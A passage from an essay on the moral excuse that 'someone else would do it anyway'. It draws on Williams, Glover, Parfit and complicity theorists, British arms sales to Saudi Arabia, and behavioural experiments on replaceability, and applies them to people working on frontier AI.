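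This is a very pure form of the lesser-evil defence, since George would help the world simply by being less keen than the other candidate. A utilitarian has to say that he should obviously accept. Williams thought this was wrong. If only outcomes matter, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, so what he should do with his life can depend on another man's enthusiasm for weapons. Williams found it absurd to demand that someone set aside a commitment he has built his life around because other people's plans have changed which choice leads to the best outcome, and he called the demand an attack on George's integrity.

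His point was about George's belief that the work is wrong, not about how bad George would feel. A utilitarian can count bad feelings, and one man's discomfort will seldom weigh much. But George's reluctance expresses his belief, and he can't treat it as just an unpleasant feeling without giving up that belief.

In a second example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers after a protest. Their captain tells Jim, a visiting botanist, that if he shoots one of them himself, the other nineteen will go free. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably, but not obviously, right that Jim should shoot. He offered no rule for deciding when integrity should give way. But he insisted that if Jim refuses, it is still the captain who has the villagers killed. If the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", Williams wrote, "he would have been lying, like most who use that phrase". Truman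 made a claim similar to the captain's about the hydrogen bomb, and Hinton made one about Google's chatbots.

Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* discusses a variation by the philosopher Victor Tadros. The soldier intends to kill only one villager, and if Jim does it for him, Jim gets some jelly beans that would otherwise go to waste. The villager is no worse off, but Tadros thinks it is surely wrong for Jim to kill him. Jim has only the replacement defence here, and hardly anyone would accept it. In the original story he can also offer the lesser-evil defence, because nineteen people live.

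The replacement defence might still work for people who contribute less directly. Christensen points out that Jim has to kill to get his jelly beans, whereas an arms exporter gets paid even if rebels destroy the weapons on delivery. The engineer with the drone offer is between these cases. She would keep her salary even if the drone never flew, but her task would be to make it find people and hit them.

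### When Glover accepts the excuse

Jonathan Glover, a philosopher at Oxford, examined the excuse in a 1975 symposium with M. J. Scott-Taggart. His paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). It begins with a scientist much like George and with British arms sales to South Africa. Glover noticed that the excuse would also cover hired killers and police torturers, since someone will always take those jobs. Most people won't take it seriously in those cases, but he thought that anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as he did, would find it very hard to refute.

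Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much. The scientist can reply that a full description of his act includes the equally qualified person waiting to replace him. If everyone in exactly that position took the job, the world would have no more weapons research than if they all refused.

Glover had more hope of finding side effects that people who use the excuse overlook. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for something useful to do. If he takes the job, the person who would otherwise have had it may not care whether his own work is useful. Refusing on principle also makes weapons research a little less respectable among colleagues, which failing to get the post does not. The scientist who refuses can campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and works as slowly as he can without being sacked, he will have to deceive his employer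 every day. Glover doubted that people can confine such dishonesty to one part of their lives, and feared that the scientist might lose the self-respect he needs to behave well at all.

Glover thought people especially underestimate what he called spirals, in which the number of people doing something affects how many others will do it. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls and still fewer buy it. Refusals to work on a weapon might spread in the same way, and Wiener perhaps hoped for this when he published his own refusal. But Glover admitted that we often can't tell where a spiral will start or how fast it will grow.

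Williams had been suspicious of such arguments. He thought utilitarians sometimes accept very implausible side effects because they lead to the respectable answer. Nobody is watching George, and other chemists have probably already made up their minds about weapons research. This seems right about an unknown graduate, but much less convincing about a famous scientist or a large company, whose refusal would be news.

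Glover accepted that side effects are sometimes too weak to defeat the scientist's excuse. He thought we should accept it if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and has almost no chance of other work. He rejected the alternative offered by Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover thought that people who live by this principle can stay morally pure while others suffer as a result. He compared them to an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov*, whose guardian angel is pulling her out of a burning lake with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners take hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks.

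The comparison is a strong argument against refusing in Jim's case, because nineteen more people would die if he refused. It is a weaker argument against George's refusal, which would only make the research go somewhat faster. It has no force in the jelly-bean case, because only Jim loses anything if he refuses.

Glover also concluded that even when "someone else would do it anyway" is a sound excuse, we should sometimes not say so publicly. Pomona College's teaching notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), explain that people would otherwise use the excuse to rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour. If he was right, it is particularly bad for a minister or chief executive to use the slogan, because every rival can hear and repeat it.

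### Wrong together

A person's contribution can also seem too small to matter. Glover imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who says that her part in a model built by a thousand people is negligible.

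In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) replaced the bandits with a thousand torturers. Each presses a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, and together they cause severe pain. He argued that even if no single torturer harms anyone, each acts wrongly, because each knows that together they make the victims suffer. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with his conclusion about imperceptible effects but found his three main arguments for it highly questionable.

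George's case is different because he would take someone else's place, while a torturer adds to what the others do. Only one applicant can get the post, and the others build no weapons. Parfit's argument therefore applies better to AI companies than to job applicants. If five companies are all building dangerous models, each can say that the other four would be enough to cause a disaster, but each is still adding to the danger.

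Parfit also suggested that an applicant who has done the best she can, given what others will do, should ask whether she belongs to a group that could do better together and whether she could persuade it to. Google's employees did this in 2018. Google could easily have replaced one engineer who refused to work on Project Maven, but thousands protesting together got the company to let the contract lapse.

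A few years later Parfit changed his mind about part of this. In the rough draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what a group does. Each person should do what has the best expected results, given what they have reason to believe. This still doesn't excuse someone who will probably make no difference, because a small chance of making one can matter a great deal. In *Reasons and Persons* he had considered an American voter with a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a presidential election. With 200 million Americans affected, voting is worthwhile if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half what the voter gives up by voting.

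Suppose refusing a job gives an engineer a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill all 8.2 billion people. Refusing would then save 8,200 lives on average. Nobody knows the real chance, and she might have a similar chance of preventing a catastrophe from inside the company, so she can't decide from this calculation alone. But it does show that refusing can be worth considering even when it will almost certainly make no difference.

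Other philosophers deny that a person must make a difference to be responsible. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in. His best-known example is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one crew had been absent, but each crew meant to help burn it. Kutz's view fits the engineer, who would be joining a project to build a weapon that kills without human approval. It fits an arms exporter less well, since he may not care what his customer does with the weapons.

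Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's account of complicity also applies to the exporter. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they argue that a person can be complicit by knowingly contributing to someone else's wrong, even without sharing its purpose. The contribution need not turn out to be essential, as long as it could have been. They discuss the camps in Zaire to which Rwandans fled in 1994. People who had carried out the genocide controlled the camps and diverted aid, so aid workers were helping killers regroup as well as keeping refugees alive. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left that November, while many other organisations stayed.

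Lepora and Goodin think that enough good can justify complicity, and those who stayed in the camps could point to the refugees they treated. The lesser-evil defence can succeed in the same way if taking part prevents something worse. The replacement defence, by contrast, shows at most that the victims are no worse off, and the only person who gains is the one who takes the job. That may be enough for someone who cares only about consequences, but anyone who agrees with Tadros about the jelly beans needs a better reason.

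### Arms for Saudi Arabia

Politicians use the excuse most openly about weapons. In 2014 the Hong Kong police fired British-made tear gas at peaceful pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then foreign secretary, called its origin "a rather immaterial point", because the police could buy the gas from the United States. Christensen cites this as an example of what Christensen calls the inconsequence argument. Hammond did not say American gas would be worse, so this was purely a replacement defence.

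His successor, Boris Johnson, went further in a House of Commons debate on 26 October 2016. Britain had licensed more than £3.3 billion of arms to Saudi Arabia since a Saudi-led coalition began bombing Yemen in March 2015, according to CAAT's *Foreign Secretary is putting arms exports to Saudi Arabia ahead of human rights*, a statement by an anti-arms-trade group. The Labour opposition wanted to suspend support for the coalition until investigators had looked into alleged war crimes. Johnson replied, according to the official record, Hansard (2016), that Britain would be "vacating a space that would rapidly be filled by other western countries", which would supply arms with "nothing like the same compunctions, criteria or respect for humanitarian law". He thought it more important that Britain would lose its moderating influence.

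Johnson combined the futility claim with two versions of the lesser-evil defence, but he did not name a country that would behave worse. France, an obvious candidate, was a member of the European Union and so was bound by the same export criteria as Britain. It may have applied them more loosely, but Johnson gave no evidence that it did. Britain's scruples would also protect people in Yemen only if Britain sometimes refused to sell, and Johnson was arguing against a general refusal.

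His two main points also partly conflict. If the Saudis could quickly replace British weapons, Britain could not get much influence by threatening to stop supplying them. It might have had influence in other ways, since one member of parliament said that British air force personnel were helping the Saudis plan their targets.

Later events suggest that they were. In March 2018 Saudi Arabia agreed in outline to buy 48 more Typhoon fighters from Britain. Germany makes part of the aircraft, and after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi that October, it stopped arms exports to the kingdom. It blocked the Typhoon sale until January 2024. France was keen to sell its own fighter instead, but the Saudis had not bought it by then. An air force that already has pilots, mechanics and spare parts for one kind of aircraft can't easily change to another.

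Johnson's argument had no legal weight. Al-Bab (2016), a website about Arab politics, pointed out that Britain could not license arms if there was "a clear risk" of their use in serious violations of humanitarian law. That test concerns what the buyer might do with British weapons and makes no exception for buyers who could get weapons elsewhere. Al-Bab thought Johnson was changing the government's argument, though he promised in the same speech to keep applying the test. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had applied the test unlawfully because it had not assessed whether earlier Saudi attacks had broken humanitarian law. Ministers stopped granting new licences for about a year.

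Christensen shows that a seller can't claim to make no difference without knowing that other suppliers would deliver the same weapons, in the same quantities, at the same time and price. Price matters because a buyer who saves money by buying from Britain can spend it on more weapons. In July 2015 Britain gave one company a licence to sell Hong Kong unlimited tear gas, under a system that kept no record of the value of sales. A government that doesn't know how much it has allowed a company to sell can't plausibly say that the sales changed nothing.

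He also describes a harm that a government can avoid adding to, even if another country makes the sale. When a government offers weapons to a brutal regime, or invites its officials to an arms fair, it tells the regime's victims that they hardly matter. Several countries can compete for the same sale, and each offer adds an insult. This is a clever reply to people who count only consequences, but a rather slight one, since the insult matters far less to people under bombardment than the bombing does.

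### How much a replacement replaces

When someone refuses to do a piece of work, others will usually do most of it, though the slogan implies that they will do either all of it or none. Suppose the company has a 95% chance of filling the engineer's post if she refuses, and her replacement would be 90% as productive. The company can then expect 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, of the work she would have done, so her refusal reduces the expected work by 14.5%. About a third of that reduction comes from the chance that the post stays empty, and the rest comes from the replacement being less productive.

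The next table repeats the calculation with other invented numbers.

| Who abstains | Chance of a replacement | Replacement's output | Share removed by abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer | 95% | 90% | 14.5% |
| An engineer with an equal waiting | 95% | 100% | 5% |
| George, with a keener rival | 95% | 120% | None (the total rises by 14%) |
| A leading company | 80% | 70% | 44% |
| A leading state | 60% | 60% | 64% |

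If there is a 95% chance that someone else will take the job, refusing it backfires only if the replacement would do over 5% more than the person who refused. The older chemist may be right that George's rival is keen enough to do that much more. But most people with a job offer should expect their replacement to do a little less than they would, for the reason 80,000 Hours gives.

The calculation covers only the effect on the company. If the replacement leaves a similar job at another AI company, that company has to replace her, and the industry as a whole loses more than 14.5%. If she would otherwise have been doing cancer research, the world loses that research too.

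When a small supplier withdraws from a market, the price rises a little, so other sellers offer more and buyers buy less. If a 1% rise in price makes buyers cut their purchases by d% and other sellers increase their sales by s%, then a fraction d / (d + s) of the withdrawn sales is not replaced. If d is 0.5 and s is 1.5, that fraction is a quarter. Other sellers replace all of the withdrawn sales only if buyers ignore the price or if those sellers can supply any amount without raising it. A government at war may buy nearly the same amount whatever the price.

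The share is likely to be larger for a leading company than for an engineer, because the company has fewer possible replacements and they are further behind. They also learn from the company, so they would advance more slowly without it. However, if a company stops alone, its rivals may hire its researchers and rent the chips it no longer needs, which would make up for some of the lost progress. A state can prevent that by stopping all its companies at once and controlling what happens to their chips. This is the main reason to expect the share to be larger still for a leading state.

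The share also depends on the period considered. If a rival would reach each new level of ability three months after the leader, the leader's restraint delays the technology by three months, which is a quarter of the first year the world would have had it but only 2.5% of the first decade. That delay matters little to someone who thinks the technology will do harm for as long as it exists, but it could matter a great deal if researchers need the time to make it safe.

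### Would they stop if the rival stopped?

People often offer the replacement defence and the lesser-evil defence together, as Johnson did. One way to tell which a speaker really relies on is to ask whether he would stop if the rival stopped. A person who takes part only to keep out someone worse would have no reason to continue. Someone using the replacement defence takes part for a different reason, such as money, and mentions the rival only to argue that he does no harm. If the rival stopped, he would lose that excuse, but he would still have his original reason to take part. It might even be stronger, because he could take over the rival's customers.

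Christensen similarly distinguishes conditional exporters, who sell only if they expect to make no difference, from unconditional ones, who sell regardless. Johnson sounds like the second kind. In the same speech he said that suspending sales would do "huge economic damage" and that the Saudi intervention was justified. Both reasons would still have applied if France and the United States had stopped selling. He may well have believed that other suppliers would be worse, but he would probably have wanted to sell anyway.

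Some people will fail this test in good faith. A company may believe that its AI will do more good than harm, and so carry on even after every rival has stopped. But then it should defend the work on its merits, and critics can ask whether the AI is safe enough.

Promising to stop if rivals do also requires no sacrifice when they are unlikely to stop. Christensen notes that even a government that has refused some licences may have done so to protect its own security or reputation. He suggests that Britain could have made a more convincing gesture by giving much of its profit from the tear gas to Hong Kong's democracy movement. An AI company could say in advance what would make it stop, let outsiders check whether it has kept its word, and support a law that binds both it and its rivals. Amodei's proposals go some way towards this, though Anthropic has not promised to stop if its rivals do.

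Of the Manhattan Project scientists who had started out of fear of a German bomb, Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in passing this test.

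## Do people act worse when they can be replaced?

Rotblat's colleagues had several reasons for staying at Los Alamos, so nobody can say how much they were influenced by the thought that the work would go on without them. Economists have tried to isolate the effect of that thought in the laboratory by offering people a small reward for doing something harmful and varying whether the harm will probably happen anyway.

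### Eight mice

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) describes an experiment with 252 people in Bonn, mainly students. In one version, each person decided alone whether to take €10 and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live for about two years. Everyone first watched a video of mice dying this way. In the other version, eight people decided at the same time about eight mice, without talking to each other. Anyone who chose the money got €10, and if even one person chose it, all eight mice died.

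When people decided alone, 46.0% took the money. In groups, 58.6% did, although one person's choice was now enough to kill eight mice. The difference is fairly modest and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). But each of the sixteen groups included someone who took the money, so all the mice in the group version died, compared with 46% when people decided alone.

A simple calculation shows why people might behave worse in a group. Suppose saving the eight mice is worth €40 to someone. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the other seven will all refuse, refusing is worth €20 to her on average, and she will turn down the €10. If she thinks the chance is only 10%, refusing is worth €4, and she will take the money. People behaved roughly like this, taking the money less often the more likely they thought they were to be pivotal. Of those who were sure they would make no difference,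 17.9% still refused, perhaps because, like Williams's George, they objected to taking part.

This link doesn't prove that beliefs drove the choices. Someone who wants the money may expect others to want it too, or may persuade herself of this afterwards. Falk and colleagues tested the second possibility in a later version of the experiment by asking 87 uninvolved people to predict what would happen. Their estimates were close to the participants' own, so there was no sign that participants had changed their beliefs to excuse themselves. The first possibility remains. Being in a group may also have made people feel foolish for refusing, since they would give up €10 while others took theirs, and the mice would probably die anyway.

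Participants greatly overestimated their own influence. About half of them put their chance of being pivotal above 10%. But if each person has a 41.4% chance of refusing, as in this experiment, the chance that seven others all refuse is about 0.2%. If participants had known this, more of them would probably have taken the money.

A laboratory had bred the mice for research, found them unsuitable and would normally have gassed them all, so the experiment saved many of them. Participants who killed a mouse on their own therefore had a strong defence, that it would have died anyway, but they learned this only afterwards. The experiment can't show how many more would have taken the money if they had known.

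### Choosing in turn

Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with 481 people and a charity for children with cancer. Each person could keep €10 or have €15 go to the charity. In groups of eight, the charity received €120 if everyone gave up their money and nothing if anyone kept it. In some groups, everyone decided at once. In others, people decided in turn and could see the earlier decisions. Most participants then unexpectedly faced the same decision again.

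| How people decided | Kept the money, first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 39.7% | almost unchanged |
| In groups, all at once | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| In groups, in turn | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| First person in each turn-taking group | 43.3% | 76.7% |

In the groups that took turns, most people kept the money once someone ahead of them had done so. In the first round, only eight of the 153 people in that position refused it.

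The people who went first are the most relevant to AI, because a leading company that holds back also has to hope that those behind it will do the same. In the first round, they behaved about as well as people deciding alone. But only two of the 17 who gave up their money saw the donation survive, and by the second round most first movers kept the money. If a leading company holds back and its rivals visibly don't, it may be much harder to get that company to hold back again.

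### Markets or repetition?

The mice come from an earlier experiment, which Falk and Szech published in *Science* in 2013 as evidence that markets erode morals. They compared people who decided alone with pairs of buyers and sellers who bargained over how to split €20. If a pair agreed, a mouse died. About 46% of people deciding alone would kill a mouse for €10, while 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less.

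Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir noticed in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020) that the people deciding alone had chosen once, while the traders had bargained ten times. They tested the effects of trading and repetition separately in an experiment in Zurich, where students could take up to 20 francs or let a charity receive 60 francs for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. The table shows the share of students who were willing to take 10 francs or less at least once.

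| | One decision | Ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding without a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition had a much larger effect than the market, which made almost no difference. Part of the repetition effect comes from the measure, which counts anyone who gives in at least once in ten decisions. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median choice instead, the shares after ten decisions fell to about 57%, still well above 41%. They suggest that a good choice in one period may make people feel entitled to a worse one later, but they did not design the experiment to test this. They also say their results don't rule out that markets sometimes erode morals.

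The large effect of repetition is a little surprising, since the people who decided alone about the cancer charity behaved almost the same the second time. Two rounds may be too few to show the effect. Students in Zurich also knew that only one of their ten decisions would count, so each decision may have felt less serious.

This dispute is less relevant to the replacement defence than it may seem. When one buyer faces one seller, either can save the mouse by refusing to trade, so neither can argue that someone else would have made the trade instead.

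### Breaking a rule one agrees with

*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) describes an experimental market in which traders could argue that if they didn't trade, others would. Five buyers and five sellers traded for small profits, and each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. In one version each person could trade only one unit, and in another up to three. In both, anyone who abstained reduced the total number of trades. In a third version each person could trade all fifteen units, so the others could easily make any trades that one person declined.

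The profits shrank as trading went on, until a buyer and a seller had only €0.20 to share. The share of people who tried to make trades that earned them very little was 16% in the first version, 32% in the second and 83% in the third. In the third version, the market behaved as if nobody cared about the vaccines. Yet when similar participants decided alone, they valued a €1.50 donation at €1.42 on average.

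A few ruthless traders alone could have produced this result, since the third version left them free to make every trade. To check, Ziegler and colleagues filled some markets only with people whose concern for the charity was close to average, and told them so. These markets did just as badly. In other sessions, the researchers showed people selected information about earlier markets. People led to expect more trading by others traded more themselves. This is better evidence than the beliefs people reported about the mice, because the researchers changed what people believed instead of only asking them.

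Participants rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all three markets, but they followed the norm against it less when someone else could take their place.

That is hard to reconcile with the clear pattern Bartling and Özdemir reported in 2017, in which people did not use the replacement excuse when a social norm condemned the selfish act, but were more inclined to act selfishly when no such norm existed. In 2023 they wrote more cautiously that their data were consistent with the possibility that a clear norm "can limit" the excuse. Perhaps a norm holds when people see little of what others do but fails in a market where they watch others break it every few seconds, though neither set of experiments settles this.

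The most worrying result for AI may come from a June 2022 version of the same paper, in which Ziegler and colleagues had participants guess afterwards how much an average person had cared about the vaccines when deciding alone. Those who had been in the markets with many units guessed far too low. They had watched people trade because others would, and concluded that those people didn't care. Someone who watches AI companies race could easily make the same mistake about the people who work there.

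### Flights, apples and shirts

Most of these participants were students, but *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) surveyed 2,369 people representative of the German population. Each made three choices: a flight or a train to Paris, apples from New Zealand or from Germany, and an ordinary or an organic cotton shirt. The option with higher carbon emissions was always cheaper. The purchases were imaginary, but a fifth of the participants had one choice carried out, either as a payment equal to the money saved or as a donation that cut emissions.

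Some people also read a replacement excuse, which for the flight was that it would take place anyway and someone else might take the seat. Others read a waste excuse, which was that the seat might stay empty. Compared with people who read no excuse, the replacement excuse raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points but had no clear effect on the share choosing the apples. The waste excuse raised the share choosing the flight by 12.1 points and also increased the share choosing each of the other two products.

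Even the small effect seen among people who read the replacement excuse may not come from the excuse itself. Another group read only neutral facts, such as that seats were still available and that other people faced the same decision. *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026), a dissertation that contains a later version of the study, reports that the effect of the replacement excuse did not differ significantly from that of these facts alone, while the effect of the waste excuse did. So telling people "someone else will" seems to have little effect, whereas behaviour changed a great deal in the vaccine market, where others really could step in.

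An AI company that has promised to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power can also use the waste excuse, by saying that the chips would otherwise sit idle. If people respond to this as they did to the empty seat, large advance commitments could make it harder for managers to stop, beyond the financial pressure to continue.

Holzmann also tested whether replaceable people want rules that bind everyone. Support for a carbon price was five points lower in a market where a second buyer could make up for one person's restraint than in a market with a single buyer. This difference appeared only when the revenue went into the general state budget. By contrast, the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government for help because of the competition.

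### From the laboratory to AI companies

An engineer choosing whether to work on frontier AI has a salary thousands of times larger than the €10 a student had at stake in these experiments, and the possible harm is larger by a similar factor. The size of the effects is therefore almost no help in estimating how many AI developers would behave differently if they thought they were irreplaceable.

She also knows much less than the students did about what will happen if she refuses. They knew the exact rules and had to guess only what a few other people would choose, while she has to guess how much of her work would still get done. Holzmann cites earlier research in which people used this kind of ambiguity to justify selfish choices, so she may form self-serving beliefs even though participants in the charity experiment did not.

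The excuse was also stronger in the mouse experiment than it usually is in AI. Once one person had taken the money, the mice would die, so a second person could do no further harm by taking it, whereas a second company with a dangerous model adds to the risk. The students also could not talk to each other, while engineers can organise, as Google's did over Project Maven.

The experiments do show that many people who think an act is wrong will do it more readily if they expect the harm to happen without them. Some AI developers therefore probably find the replacement defence sincerely persuasive. That doesn't make the defence valid, and people who use it may know that. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for helping to hide the energy company Enron's losses. He said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

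They recommend that organisations make individuals clearly responsible for their actions. For example, an AI company could give one named person the power to stop a release. That person could still say that a rival would release something similar, but not that a colleague would have approved the release instead.

Surveys give some idea of how many AI researchers continue their work despite serious worries. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers by AI Impacts in late 2023, found that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reported that 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

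These answers don't show why the researchers carry on. Many may expect the benefits to outweigh the danger, as Hinton did for most of his career, or think that their own work makes AI safer. The start-up employee who mentioned his nice house and car gave another reason, which people are probably less willing to admit in a survey. Public remarks can't show which reason is most common, because they come from the few who choose to speak.

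A survey could come closer to testing this by asking researchers whether they would stop if every other developer did. It could also borrow a method from the vaccine market by giving a random half of them evidence about how hard it is for their company to fill jobs like theirs, then asking all of them whether they would be willing to leave. If the evidence made people more willing to leave, at least some of them had been relying on the belief that someone else would take the job.
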